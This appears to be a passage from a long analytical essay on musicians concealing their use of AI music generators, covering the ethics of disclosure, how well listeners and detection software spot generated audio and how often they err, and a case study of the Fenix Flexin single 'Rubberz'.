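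Economists call this a coordination problem. A long silence could end suddenly without anyone changing their opinion of AI. But admitting AI use may not become less risky as more writers do it. SZA could refuse to work with all 100 writers as easily as with one, and then each of them would still do best to keep quiet. Openness would also hurt a producer who charges extra because clients wrongly believe he does everything by hand, while a rival who really does work by hand would gain.

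Lauren Christy, Maggie Reaves and Joe Nichols all talk quite freely about using AI for demos, but far fewer people admit to generated sound on a finished hit. Demos are the easiest use to hide, so fear of exposure is probably not the main reason people talk. They are probably more open about demos because the public never hears them, so admitting to AI there carries less risk. Generated sound may also be rarer on hits.

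### Those who spoke

Most of the people who have spoken about using AI had less to lose by it, or something to gain. Timbaland was launching a company with an AI-generated artist, so he needed the publicity. He had also come to think his career was finished, and said in March 2025, "I thought it was over." The producer Mike Dean implied that Timbaland was promoting AI only for the money, according to Complex.

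Being open about using Suno caused Timbaland a problem he might have avoided by keeping quiet. In June 2025 he posted a demonstration on TikTok in which he put a beat by the producer K Fresh into Suno, without permission, and got back a close copy. If he had done this in private, K Fresh might never have found out. Some of the anger at Timbaland was therefore about how he had treated another musician, and a songwriter who uploads only her own work wouldn't have to fear that.

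Tyga spoke when many listeners already suspected him, so silence was no longer protecting him. The same was true of Fenix Flexin, who admitted using AI on "Rubberz" after months of denials (Catlin, *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer*, 2026). Kid Rock spoke before he was accused. In October 2026 he said he had used Suno for choir and orchestral passages on a forthcoming album and called it "another tool" (IBTimes UK, *Kid Rock Says He Used AI on Upcoming Album 'Halfway 2 Jesus'*, 2026). The earlier admissions may have made his easier, as the coordination argument would predict, but a handful of celebrities is too few to show a trend. All of them also have their own audiences, so unlike most songwriters, they don't depend on another artist to choose their songs.

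Christy does depend on that, but she spoke anyway, telling Rolling Stone, "The train has left the station." With several hits behind her, she can perhaps afford to lose a client more easily than a writer waiting for a first cut. But money doesn't explain every case. Some people are just frank, and Swims may not have expected a conference talk in Sydney to reach so many people.

### Those who were accused

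Secrecy about AI use also harms artists who don't use it. The country star Morgan Wallen denied using AI when he was accused of it, but listeners had heard firm denials from Tyga and Fenix Flexin that turned out to be false. Denials are easy to make, so artists who are telling the truth can't prove it with a denial alone.

Listeners are also poor judges of whom to accuse. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) reports an experiment with 152 people in which one group heard a calm human piece and a calm AI piece without labels. About 80% thought the human piece was AI, and 76% thought the AI piece was human. With only one pair of pieces, these figures don't measure how often listeners are wrong in general. But they show that a large majority can be wrong about the same recording, so commenters may be mistaken even when they all agree.

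Results from the group that had to guess in Stammer and colleagues' experiment suggest that suspicion of AI use can do damage even without proof. A singer who has never opened Suno may therefore suffer some of the same harm as one who uses it, without getting any of the benefit. Such singers would gain the most if others were open about using AI, but they have little power to bring that about.

### Whether the silence is wrong

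Tyga compared AI with Auto-Tune, the software that corrects a singer's pitch. Some people opposed it, he said, "but real artists took it and used it". Saving Country Music replies that Auto-Tune still needs a person to sing, while Suno can produce the whole performance and relies on recordings by artists who never agreed to that use.

The first half of that reply applies to only some uses. Tyga says he wrote and sang everything on *$tarface* and that AI generated only the music, so the album still has a human singer. But the generated guitar solos replaced a guitarist, which pitch correction never does. With a Suno demo, the generator replaces a performance the public would never have heard, and the star then sings the song from scratch.

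Saving Country Music points out that the objection about other people's recordings applies to all these uses, including demos. But it is mainly an objection to using the software, so a writer who believed it ought to stop using Suno rather than disclose that they use it. Disclosure would still matter to listeners who share the objection, because they can't avoid this music without knowing which songs were made with the software.

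Auto-Tune's history is also less encouraging than Tyga suggests. Listeners could plainly hear the effect on Cher's "Believe" in 1998 and in the songs that made T-Pain's career. But singers who use it to hide poor pitch still face accusations nearly thirty years later. If AI follows the same course, audiences may accept an openly artificial sound long before they forgive musicians for hiding their use of AI.

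Ghostwriters and session players are a closer comparison. Pop stars have long sung other people's words, and session musicians have played on records by bands whose fans assumed the members were playing. If nobody owed listeners an explanation then, it is hard to see why a songwriter owes them one for using AI on a demo. But not everyone accepts that premise, and the country singer Zach Bryan, commenting on AI songwriting, also criticised artists who don't write their own songs.

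Ghostwriters, and usually session players, agree to stay anonymous and are paid for it, but the musicians whose recordings trained Suno's earlier models neither agreed nor were paid. Using licensed models could address this if the money reached the players. The musicians' union is fighting over that money in its suit against Universal and Warner.

Whether hiding AI use deceives people depends on what they think they are getting. Friedrichsen and colleagues found that pop listeners would pay less for a song once they knew it was AI-generated, so a label that hides a wholly generated vocal withholds information its customers care about. Wu and Holmes say that passing off AI music as human may give listeners a deeper experience, but to the detriment of the human musicians whose work went into it. When humans record a song that began as a Suno demo, fans are not misled about who is singing and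 playing. The song's publisher has a stronger claim to be told than the fans do, because the generator may have written part of the melody.

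## Detecting AI in a finished recording

A songwriter can keep AI use secret only if nobody can detect it in the recording. Most listeners can't, although the best-known evidence for this is weaker than it seems.

### What listeners can hear

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos, working for Deezer, played three songs to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked them which were wholly AI-generated. Two of the songs were, and the next month Wendel announced for Deezer that 97% of people had failed the test. The songs were rock, and the human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

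BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* turned an Ipsos survey result into a headline that only 3% of listeners can tell the difference. But respondents passed only if they were right about all three songs, according to a Verge article copied by The Verge Today. Tossing a coin for each song would give a 12.5% chance of passing. The respondents did far worse, so at least one song probably misled most of them. For example, if half were right about each of two songs and only 12% about the third, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.12 = 3% would pass. The headline figure could have been quite different with three other songs.

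The Verge's writer played the same three songs to ten people. Only one got all three right, but 43% of the individual answers were correct. Several told him that one song was so obviously AI that they suspected a trap and answered that it was real.

*Echoes of Humanity* (2025) tested whether people could pick out the AI song from a pair, one made with Suno and one by an independent artist. They chose correctly 53% of the time, according to Scientific American, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 66% when the two songs were similar in style, perhaps because people could then compare voices and structure instead of genres. Suno had released a better model by the time the study came out, so 66% may be too high for today's songs.

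Musical training doesn't seem to help much. The listeners who did so poorly in Chang and Jing's experiment had at least three years of conservatory-level training. However, the AI excerpts came from a small program that imitated a personal style, so Suno's AI vocals might be easier to spot. But in *Melody or Machine* (2025), people chose which of two songs sounded more realistic, and several sets of AI songs ranked above the human ones.

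### What a generator leaves in the sound

Software can detect AI-generated music from traces that listeners don't notice. A generator's decoder expands a compressed representation of the music into tens of thousands of audio samples per second, usually in several steps. At each step, a layer called a transposed convolution spreads out the values it receives and fills the gaps, which leaves small peaks of energy at evenly spaced frequencies.

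Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) give the rule for a single layer in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*. A layer that turns f values a second into kf leaves peaks at 0, f, 2f and so on, up to half the new rate. For example, a layer that turns 6,000 values a second into 48,000 leaves five peaks, at 0, 6,000, 12,000, 18,000 and 24,000 hertz. Several layers in a row leave a denser pattern.

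The positions of the peaks depend on the decoder's design, not on the music used to train it. Deezer's researchers trained the same design on different music collections and found the peaks in the same places. A generator trained only on licensed songs should therefore be just as easy to recognise as one trained on pirated songs.

Deezer's published method uses these peaks. The program averages the strength of each frequency over the whole track, which blurs the music but leaves the fixed peaks. It then subtracts a smooth curve, keeps the range from 5,000 to 16,000 hertz, and passes the result to a simple statistical model trained on human and AI tracks. The method was more than 99% accurate in the researchers' tests. Dugelay and colleagues' newer detector compares a track with the stored pattern of one generator and looks for the best match.

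Other developers train a neural network on spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time, without specifying which features separate AI music from human music. The network may then learn differences that are unrelated to AI. For example, if the human examples are mostly classical and the AI examples mostly pop, it may learn to recognise classical music instead.

In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin passed 25,000 human-made tracks through several decoders and trained a network to tell the copies from the originals. Both versions contained the same music, so the traces left by the decoders were the only reliable difference. The network was right 99.8% of the time on excerpts shorter than a second.

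A detector trained this way recognises the traces a decoder leaves, regardless of who wrote or played the music. This could cause false alarms, because musicians use similar software for purposes other than generating music. Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* that a popular stem separator contains the same type of layer and may leave similar traces, although it didn't seem to affect their results. Repairing and separating recordings are among musicians' most common uses of AI, so the possibility of false alarms deserves more testing.

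### New generators and unfamiliar music

Accuracy above 99% normally applies to generators that the developers had when training the detector. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza et al., 2026) compared 11 detectors on a collection of more than 361,000 tracks, with AI music from ten generators. The five best were between 99.5% and 99.8% accurate, and Deezer's published method reached 97.6%. Two commercial products did worse. Ircam Amplify missed 29% of the AI tracks, and Resemble AI, whose main business is detecting fake speech, marked 71% of the human tracks as AI. The comparison is a little unfair to these two, since Liu and colleagues trained the other nine on the same collection.

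The best networks often stayed above 95% when tested on a generator left out of their training, but Deezer's method became erratic. Afchar and colleagues had found that a detector trained on one family of decoders was right about almost none of the tracks from another family, when guessing would have got half of them right. The detector evidently labels a track "human" whenever it finds no trace of the kind it was trained on, so that label shows little more than the absence of a familiar generator.

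In *ArtifactBench*, Oh (2026) tested four public detectors on newly assembled tracks. Deezer's published method caught 97% of the Suno tracks and 88% of the Udio tracks, but only 33% of tracks in a collection from a wider range of generators. Oh notes that Deezer runs a different version on its own service. SpecTTTra, a network that had performed excellently on its developers' own collection, tended to rate human tracks as more likely to be AI than the AI tracks. ArtifactNet, which Oh also developed, performed best, catching 87%.

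Detectors also go out of date. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) describes five detectors trained on Suno v3.5. Their scores were low for music from before that model's release in summer 2024, rose sharply afterward, and later fell again. AI music hardly became rarer, so newer generators probably left traces that the detectors hadn't been trained to recognize.

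Updating a detector is fairly easy. Dugelay and colleagues' program trains in under five minutes on an ordinary graphics card once the audio has been prepared, and anyone can generate new examples. Deezer says it can extend its detector to practically any generator for which it has examples. But if Suno's v6 has a new decoder, its songs must have been harder to detect for at least a short period.

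For human musicians, false alarms matter more. Liu and colleagues tested their detectors on 8,672 tracks uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, when modern generators didn't exist. Deezer's method wrongly flagged 5.6% of them as AI. The best of the neural networks flagged 20%, and most of the others flagged more than 40%, including some that had wrongly flagged almost nothing in the original collection. Deezer's method may have done well partly because it is biased towards classifying tracks as human.

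Oh found that the same method had a false positive rate of 2% on one collection of human-made music and 21% on another, which Oh had chosen to be difficult. The 21% is a rough figure because the second collection had only 73 tracks, and Oh set some of those aside. Still, a detector's false positive rate evidently depends on the music it is tested on.

### What ordinary processing does

Few released songs reach listeners exactly as a generator made them, because engineers adjust the tone and loudness and streaming services compress the files. Some of Liu and colleagues' detectors worked well after most of these changes. But compression in some formats raised the share of tracks that Ircam Amplify missed from under a third to more than half, and one common type of edit raised the share missed by Deezer's published method to over 90%.

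Retraining a detector on processed music usually restores most of its accuracy. Dugelay and colleagues instead designed their detector so that one common edit would hardly affect it. Neither approach is a permanent solution because, as Afchar and colleagues write, "there will always be an unseen manipulation or generation method".

Processing can also change how often a detector wrongly flags human music. A detector gives each track a score and flags those that pass a threshold chosen by its owner. *IncrementDET* (2026) shows that thresholds set on clean audio become unreliable when the audio is degraded, even though AI and human tracks still score differently. A label that chose its threshold using studio files couldn't assume the same false positive rate for compressed ones.

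Other sounds can also cover the traces. *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring* (2026) describes a small detector that was 99.97% accurate on music that wasn't in its training data. But detectors' F1 scores, which reflect both missed AI tracks and false alarms, fall below 60% when broadcast speech covers most of the music, according to Rigaud and colleagues. A rapper's voice over an AI-generated sample could have a similar effect.

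### AI parts in a human record

Most detectors give one answer for the whole track, which doesn't suit a record that is mostly human. Rigaud and colleagues split each of 150 songs into voice and backing, then passed one of the two through a neural codec to imitate an AI part. They tested these part-"AI" songs with a whole-track detector that had made no mistakes on the fully human and fully "AI" versions.

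The detector flagged 55% of the tracks that had an AI voice over a human backing at the songs' original balance. The share fell to 12% when the researchers made the voice much quieter and rose to 89% when they made it much louder. The detector flagged at least 97% of the tracks that had a human voice over an AI backing at every level, probably because drums and cymbals fill the high frequencies where the traces of AI are. A service that used this detector would miss many AI singers and label many human singers' records as wholly AI.

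Producers who use an AI-generated sample often add their own drums and bass, so the AI part is smaller than a whole backing. Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, measured the effect of that. They mixed human stems and imitation AI stems from 240 songs in more than 21,000 combinations, and defined the AI share of each mix by energy:

AI share = energy of the AI stems ÷ energy of all the stems.

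Suppose a rapper's voice has an energy of 5, human drums and bass together have 3, and an AI-generated horn loop has 2. The AI share of the total energy is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. When the AI share was below one half, an ordinary detector typically gave the mix a score of about 0.05 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it would probably classify this record as human-made.

The instrument matters as well as the amount of AI audio. AI drums and guitars clearly raised the detector's score, whereas AI vocals and bass made much less difference. Horns weren't tested separately. Producers also tend to cut up and alter their samples, which may further weaken the traces of AI.

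Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues then trained a network to estimate the AI share of a mix. Its estimates were wrong by 7.6 percentage points on average, a large improvement. But it typically put wholly human mixes at 5% to 10%, so a record label that got a reading of 8% couldn't reliably tell whether the mix contained a quiet AI string line or no AI at all.

Liu and colleagues tested detectors on tracks made by humans and AI together, and one network missed none of them. They made these tracks by having a generator remix human recordings, so all the audio had been through a decoder. The tracks therefore resemble a Nashville writer's voice memo after Suno has turned it into a demo. The result is little evidence that a detector would catch one generated part in a human record.

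### Finding the AI stem

Rigaud and colleagues found that separating a recording into stems and testing each one works badly. When a human sang over an AI backing, the detector marked the human voice as AI in 95% of cases, because the separator had spread traces of the backing into the vocal stem.

The better method leaves the mix intact. A detector scores the mix in two-second pieces, and the separator only estimates how loud the voice is in each frequency range. A high score probably means that the voice is AI if the voice dominates, but the backing is the likelier source if the voice is barely audible. A small network learns to combine the two measurements, and the program averages the network's answers over the song. This cut the share of human singers wrongly marked as AI from 95% to 26%. That is still far too high to base accusations on, and the true share may be higher because the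 separator's developers had trained it on the same songs.

*A Stem-Agnostic Approach to Hybrid AI Music Detection* (Namballa, Rigaud and Hennequin, 2026) extended the idea so that one model can check any stem. The model did well on vocals and drums and fairly well on guitar, but gave more false alarms on piano and was no better than chance on bass. A bass has most of its energy at low frequencies, where the decoder's traces are hardest to find, and the separator discards much of the rest. The method also requires each stem to be entirely human or entirely AI, which isn't the case when an AI horn loop shares a stem with a human organist.

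All three groups made their "AI" stems by passing human recordings through the same codec, EnCodec, and none used mastered records. So it is unclear how well any of these methods would detect a real Suno part in a released song.

Testing short segments is another way to find partial use, such as a generated bridge. Rigaud and colleagues' detector caught 99.7% of ten-second pieces of wholly AI music and 96.9% of one-second pieces. It wrongly flagged 0.025% of ten-second pieces of human music and 2% of one-second pieces. At those rates, a three-minute human song tested in one-second pieces would set off 3.6 false alarms on average. Tested in ten-second pieces, only about one such song in 220 would set off any, but pieces that long can't pinpoint a two-second sample.

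These methods can't detect AI use in a human recording of a song that began as an AI demo, because no generated sound is left. If Joe Nichols's band and singers made all the sounds on "Say La V", the recording should pass every test in this section, and rightly so.

Evidence in the composition is much weaker. Liu and colleagues found AI tracks with piano chords of more than ten notes, guitar lines that went past the end of the fretboard, and wind parts that left the player no time to breathe. Session musicians would have to correct all of these before they could play the song. Strange chord changes might survive, but human songwriters write them too. Software can look for statistical signs of AI in the lyrics, though Rigaud and colleagues describe its performance as limited. It would find nothing in a song by Lauren Christy, who writes her own words.

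### How many human artists a detector accuses

Even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations. How many of a detector's flags are right depends on how common AI is among the tracks it checks:

share of flags that are right = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of tracks that are AI, c is the share of AI tracks that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate.

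The table applies this to a catalogue of one million tracks and a detector that catches 90% of AI tracks. The rates of 2% and 21% are the two Oh found for Deezer's published method. The rate of 0.2% assumes that Deezer's claim of 99.8% accuracy, reported by ForkLog, applies equally to human tracks.

| False positive rate | Human tracks flagged if 1% of tracks are AI | Flags that are right | Human tracks flagged if 50% of tracks are AI | Flags that are right |
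|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,980 | 82% | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 2% | 19,800 | 31% | 10,000 | 98% |
| 21% | 207,900 | 4% | 105,000 | 81% |

If a detector wrongly flags 2% of human-made tracks, a flag is almost certainly right when half the tracks are AI, as with new uploads to Deezer. When only 1% are AI, more than two-thirds of the same detector's flags are wrong. A service might therefore be justified in acting on flags among new uploads but not among recordings by established artists.

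The number of artists wrongly flagged depends on how the detector's errors are spread. Suppose 1% of a million tracks are AI, the 990,000 human tracks belong to 99,000 artists with ten tracks each, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of the human tracks. If the errors fall at random, each artist has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of having at least one track flagged, so about 18,000 artists are affected. If the errors instead come from features of certain artists' sound, so that everything they release is flagged, the same 19,800 errors fall on only 1,980 artists. Those artists would be in a much worse position, because having all ten tracks flagged would look like proof that they used AI.

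Deezer now receives a little under 90,000 human-made tracks a day. If its detector wrongly flagged 0.2% of them, that would be around 170 tracks a day, or about 62,000 a year. Its real error rate may be much lower, because a company can raise its threshold for flagging a track and accept missing more AI tracks.

The researchers monitoring broadcasts set each of their five detectors so that it flagged none of 5,000 human tracks, and counted a track as AI only if all five agreed. Even so, a new human track of the same kind has about one chance in 5,000 of scoring higher than all the tracks used to set a detector's threshold. At that rate, a single detector would wrongly flag about 20,000 tracks in a catalogue of 100 million human tracks. Requiring all five to agree reduces the number, but perhaps not by much if they all make the same mistakes.

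A detector would make few mistakes on hit records, but each one would be public. Suppose ten songs on a chart of 100 contain some generated sound, and a detector catches half of them because the traces are partial. At a false positive rate of 2%, it flags five songs correctly and about two wrongly. Nobody could tell from the flags alone which two were wrong. Dugelay and colleagues warn that such mistakes can irreparably damage a musician's income and reputation, and want people to review the scores before anyone acts on them.

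### The honor system

The major labels reportedly use an "honor system", based on the claim that no software reliably detects AI music. That claim seems about right for the kinds of use Rolling Stone described, but it understates how well existing software can detect songs made entirely with AI.

There is reason to doubt that people declare AI use honestly. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) reports that people who submitted AI-generated or AI-assisted tracks had labelled about a third of them as human-made, which would be roughly 13% of all the new music in the study. Most of these people were presumably not hitmakers. Some may have been lying, while others may not have thought that a little AI assistance counted.

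Deezer has run its own detector since the beginning of 2025. It labels wholly AI tracks and leaves them out of recommendations and editorial playlists, and in April 2026 it stopped offering them in high-quality audio. According to ForkLog, Deezer found more than 13.4 million such tracks in a year. In January 2026 it moved to sell the technology to other companies. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports what share of Apple Music's new uploads are synthetic, so Apple Music must have some way of recognising AI too. Spotify wasn't labelling AI music in August 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025).

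Distributors, which deliver artists' recordings to the streaming services, also have detection tools. Liu and colleagues' list of commercial systems includes AI Radar, from the French company Believe, and a product from Audible Magic, whose recognition service the record labels used to search Suno's training data. The record labels can therefore get detection tools from existing suppliers. But Deezer tags only tracks made entirely by AI, and methods for finding a single AI stem were still experimental in autumn 2026.

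A label could detect AI better than a streaming service if it asked producers for the separate stems of each record. It could then test each stem directly, without separation software spreading the traces of AI from one stem to another. A bass part would probably still be difficult to test, and a producer could send a re-recorded stem or leave one out. For a song that began as an AI demo, the label would have to ask the writer for the demo and trust that it received the right file.

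## "Rubberz": a hit whose AI use was denied, then admitted

The best-documented dispute of 2026 over hidden AI use concerned "Rubberz", a synth-pop single by Fenix Flexin, a Los Angeles rapper and founding member of the group Shoreline Mafia. He denied in June that the song was AI. By the time he admitted using AI in August, the song had reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. Stems and a detector both played a part in the dispute.

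### From release to admission

Listeners suspected the song was AI-generated before it came out. Fenix was known for trap-influenced West Coast rap, but he had posted snippets in which a bright voice sang in a British accent over 1980s synthesizers. When an interviewer asked him on 2 June whether it was AI, he didn't deny it, according to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026). He said he could understand the suspicion, since the music was so far from what people expected of him, and that he had grown up hearing his father play similar music.

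The single came out on 5 June. HotNewHipHop called it "one of the year's most welcome surprises" and assumed Fenix was putting on the accent. On 9 June he answered the doubters under a video of himself performing the song. XXL's *Fenix Flexin’s Viral Song ‘Rubberz’ Has People Convinced It’s AI* quotes his reply: "No sirrrrrrr, recorded same as all music I do!" He wrote that the only differences were Auto-Tune, reverb and "my fake uk accent". The video didn't support his denial, because he seemed to be lip-syncing.

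He then tried singing without a backing track. In *Is Fenix Flexin Using AI For "Rubberz" Hit?*, illseed (2026) thought the result didn't sound that good but found his explanation of the accent fairly persuasive. Newsletter writer Andre Gee described a clip, possibly from the same video, in which Fenix told two men on a Los Angeles street that the song wasn't made with AI and half-heartedly sang a few lines. If Fenix can put on the accent in the street, he could have sung the record, but the clip isn't evidence that he did.

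His producer, Purps On The Beat, also denied that AI had made the song. But Stereogum reported that he defended AI as another tool for musicians and called Auto-Tune more or less the same thing.

The song kept climbing and was at number 58 by about the start of August, according to The Verge's *Is this Billboard Hot 100 hit AI slop?* On 30 July the producer Medasin published a video claiming to show how Fenix had made it. Fenix posted what he said were the song's stems, then deleted them within hours. On 3 August the company whose generator Medasin had named released a detector for its own songs, and by 7 August Fenix had admitted using AI.

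### Medasin's evidence

Medasin said the song came from Treblo, a free, little-known generator called Sonauto until two days before the release of "Rubberz". He had worked this out about a month earlier but had expected a journalist to report it.

His best evidence is a snippet Fenix posted on Instagram before the release, which showed an audio file whose name ended in "Sonauto.mp3". The timing fits, since files downloaded before the company changed its name would have carried the old one. The screenshot is unlikely to be forged, because Fenix himself later referred to "da app". The file name doesn't show how much of the generated audio is in the released song, since a singer could play an AI demo to his followers and then record the song from scratch.

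Medasin also reproduced the vocal style in Treblo without much trouble. On its own, this is weak evidence of AI use, because a singer familiar with the Smiths could produce a similar voice. Treblo evidently isn't limited to one kind of voice, since Medasin also used it to make imitation Eminem tracks. The demonstration matters more alongside the change in Fenix's own voice, which fans knew as nasal and found unrecognisable on "Rubberz".

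The lyrics are harder to judge as evidence. When Medasin asked for eighties synthwave about a rapper's lifestyle, Treblo produced a line about heavy diamond chains and another about a face in champagne bubbles. "Rubberz" mentions a heavy diamond chain and a face in a glass. A reporter who tried similar prompts got a rhyme of "finger" and "linger" on the first attempt and found that the program kept producing it. The reporter noted that "Rubberz" has the same rhyme.

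What matters is how much more often Treblo uses such phrases than human songwriters do. Suppose the rhyme turns up in one in five of Treblo's songs in this style and in one in 500 human ones. Finding it in "Rubberz" would then multiply the odds that the words came from Treblo by

(1/5) ÷ (1/500) = 100.

If diamond chains turn up in a third of both, they add no evidence. These rates are hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Medasin also picked his examples after hearing the results, and he could have left out songs that didn't match. Treblo might also have learned the phrases from "Rubberz" if its developers had retrained it on recent hits, though eight weeks would be quick for that.

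Even a perfect match would mainly be evidence about the lyrics. It would count against Fenix's claim that he freestyled them, but it wouldn't show that the vocals were generated, because a singer can perform generated lyrics himself.

Together, the three pieces make a strong case that Treblo played some part in "Rubberz", but they are weaker support for Medasin's claim that the song was "fully" AI-generated.

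### Why the stems proved little

Fenix's stems would have been good evidence twenty years ago, when only someone with access to the recording session was likely to have them. Now anybody can run a finished song through a stem separator and get the vocals, drums, bass and remaining instruments as four files. This works on both human recordings and Treblo songs, so having these files shows only that somebody had the finished track.

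Medasin said this was what Fenix had done. He also thought he could see layers of Fenix's real voice underneath the generated one, which he took for an attempt to make the song look legitimate. Catlin (2026), in *Is This Song of the Summer Actually Made With AI?*, reports that Medasin called himself "100% certain". Seeing a project on a screen can't justify that much confidence, but he was probably right about the main point, and Fenix's deletion of the post did not weaken it.

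A full session would have been more convincing. It normally contains things that a separator cannot recover from a mix, such as abandoned vocal takes, the notes someone played on each synthesizer, and separate tracks for the kick and snare drums. Fenix could also have sung the song live for an audience, with the original microphone settings and effects. One of the first commenters had asked for "a REAL live performance" in June.

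### Treblo's classifier

Treblo's detector, the Treblo AI Music Classifier, checks only whether a song was made with Treblo, and works best on Treblo songs that people have altered little or not at all. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) reports that the site's staff uploaded the SoundCloud version of "Rubberz" and got the result "Very likely Treblo".

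Stereogum gives Treblo's stated false positive rate as below 1 in 10,000. The Verge's *Sure seems like Fenix Flexin used AI music generator Treblo* gives it as below 1 in 1,000. The difference matters less than it might seem. Imagine a sceptic who thought before the test that there was only a 1% chance of Treblo's involvement, and suppose the tool catches 90% of Treblo songs. After the verdict, the sceptic should put the chance at

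(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 99%

with the lower rate, and at about 90% with the higher one.

However, both figures come from Treblo, and other developers' detectors have made far more mistakes on unfamiliar music than on their own test collections. If the tool wrongly flagged 5% of human-made synth-pop, the same sceptic would put the chance that the song used AI at only 15%. Someone who had already seen the file name and put the chance at 50% would still reach 95%. The classifier's result is therefore convincing mainly when added to Medasin's evidence. Treblo published the code, so outsiders can measure the error rate themselves.

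The company had an interest in the result, since a hit made with its product is good advertising. But it is also better placed than anyone to build such a tool, because it knows its own software and can generate as many examples as it needs. The classifier rated a song by Tyga "Likely Treblo" a few days before Tyga admitted using AI. This is modest evidence that the classifier works, although his admission would have been true whichever AI program he had used.

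Treblo's co-founder Ryan Tremblay said that someone "appears to have used our model" and had found a sound that millions of listeners liked. He also said the company had not been in touch with Fenix and had not known of the song until after it charted. Stereogum took his statement as apparent confirmation, but it is weaker than that, because "appears" suggests that Tremblay was also inferring that the model was used, perhaps from the classifier. He didn't mention any account records showing who generated the song and when, which would have been far better evidence.

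None of the well-known general detectors had flagged "Rubberz" over the summer. This is only a rough indication, because it isn't clear which ones people tried or what scores they got. But it would make sense if the developers had trained them mostly on Suno and Udio songs. Fans who took a "human" result as support for Fenix were relying on software that may never have been trained on a Treblo song.

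Euronews' *'You can smell the wires'* (2026) gives "a definitive yes" to the question of whether fans and artists can tell when music is AI-generated. But fans of Fenix could compare the song with years of his real voice, which listeners in an experiment can't do. Accusations of this kind are also common. Another commenter quoted by XXL complained that people were saying the same about a song by the rapper EST Gee. One correct accusation doesn't show how many of the others are wrong.

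### What Fenix admitted

Fenix admitted using AI in reply to an Instagram comment pointing out that Tyga had owned up to it. "Never said I didn't use AI," he wrote, according to Catlin, adding that it had "nun to do with the recording process". He said he hadn't known what the app was until the song was being mixed and people began commenting. He also defended using AI, saying "Ain't nothing wrong with using new technology as a tool".

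The first statement doesn't fit what he had said before. His written denial in June can just about be read as a claim about recording alone, but in the street clip he said AI hadn't made the song. His list of the "only" differences between the song and his other records also left out AI.

The second is more interesting because it could be partly true. Purps might have generated the music for "Rubberz" and sent it to Fenix, who then sang over it without asking where it came from. That would also explain why a file with "Sonauto" in its name was on Fenix's screen before he knew what Sonauto was.

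If he meant instead that "Rubberz" was an AI demo that people later recorded from scratch, the classifier's result is evidence against that, because a new recording would contain no generated audio to detect. The released record probably does contain generated audio, though Fenix still disputes this.

However, the classifier can't establish who is singing. Rigaud and colleagues' whole-track detector flagged nearly every song that had a human voice over an AI backing, and Treblo's tool may behave the same way. The evidence that the lead vocal is generated is the unfamiliar voice, Medasin's imitations and the apparent lip-syncing. Those are reasonable grounds for believing it, but Fenix has not admitted that the vocal is generated, and he has admitted less than many headlines claimed. The Verge's *Fenix Flexin isn’t even denying using AI to make ‘Rubberz’ anymore* says more carefully that he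 "appears to have admitted" using AI.

### The first AI-generated Hot 100 hit

Stereogum called "Rubberz" the first AI-generated hit to reach the Hot 100, and Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts* called it the first AI record to do so. Whether it was first depends on which parts were generated. If Treblo made the music and the lead vocal, the label fits even with a few layers of Fenix's own voice underneath. If Fenix sang the lead himself, "Rubberz" is a human performance with a generated backing, and more songs could claim to have come first. Drake, for example, had rapped over a sample with a Udio voice two years before. Earlier hits might also contain generated parts that nobody has noticed, so "first" can only mean the first known.

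In March, however, the introduction to Science Friday's *AI Music Is On The Charts. Where Does It Go From Here?* (2026) had put AI-generated songs on "the Billboard top 100 charts". If that were literally true, "Rubberz" would lose its record. But Billboard publishes many charts, and the programme was probably referring loosely to acts like Xania Monet, whose "Let Go, Let God" had placed on a gospel songs chart, according to The Needle Drop's *WE'RE F**KED*.

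Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk" reached number one on the Country Digital Sales chart, which Semancik (2025), in *Your new favorite band may be AI*, considers less remarkable than a place on the Hot 100. The sales chart counts paid downloads in one genre, and few people still buy downloads, so a fairly small group of buyers can put a song at the top. The Hot 100 combines streams, radio play and sales across all genres. Reaching number 58 on the Hot 100 probably required a much larger audience than reaching number one on the country chart.

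The earlier acts also differ from Fenix in what they told listeners. Xania Monet's creator is open about using AI. Fenix is a real rapper with a career and a recognisable face, so listeners had good reason to assume the voice was his. Someone who avoids Monet because they object to AI music could still have bought "Rubberz" in June because Fenix had denied using AI.

### What the case adds to Rolling Stone's report

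David Baron told Rolling Stone in March that he was convinced AI-generated music had already reached the Billboard charts. "Rubberz" came out three months later, so he can't have been referring to it, but it is a concrete example of the kind of hit he had only asserted existed. A known artist had a national hit with AI-generated sound on it and denied using AI for two months.

"Rubberz" fits less well with what the other witnesses described, which was mostly demos and imitation soul samples. Fenix released the song under his own name, and its style and voice were so unlike his usual ones that fans objected before they had heard all of it.

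The case is also unrepresentative because exposing it took an unlucky file name, a producer willing to spend weeks on the matter, and a company that had built a detector for its own product. A producer who generates two bars of horns, renames the file and adds drums would probably escape all three. Cases that become public are likely to be the careless or conspicuous ones, so nobody can estimate from one of them how many undetected cases are on the charts.

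### After the admission

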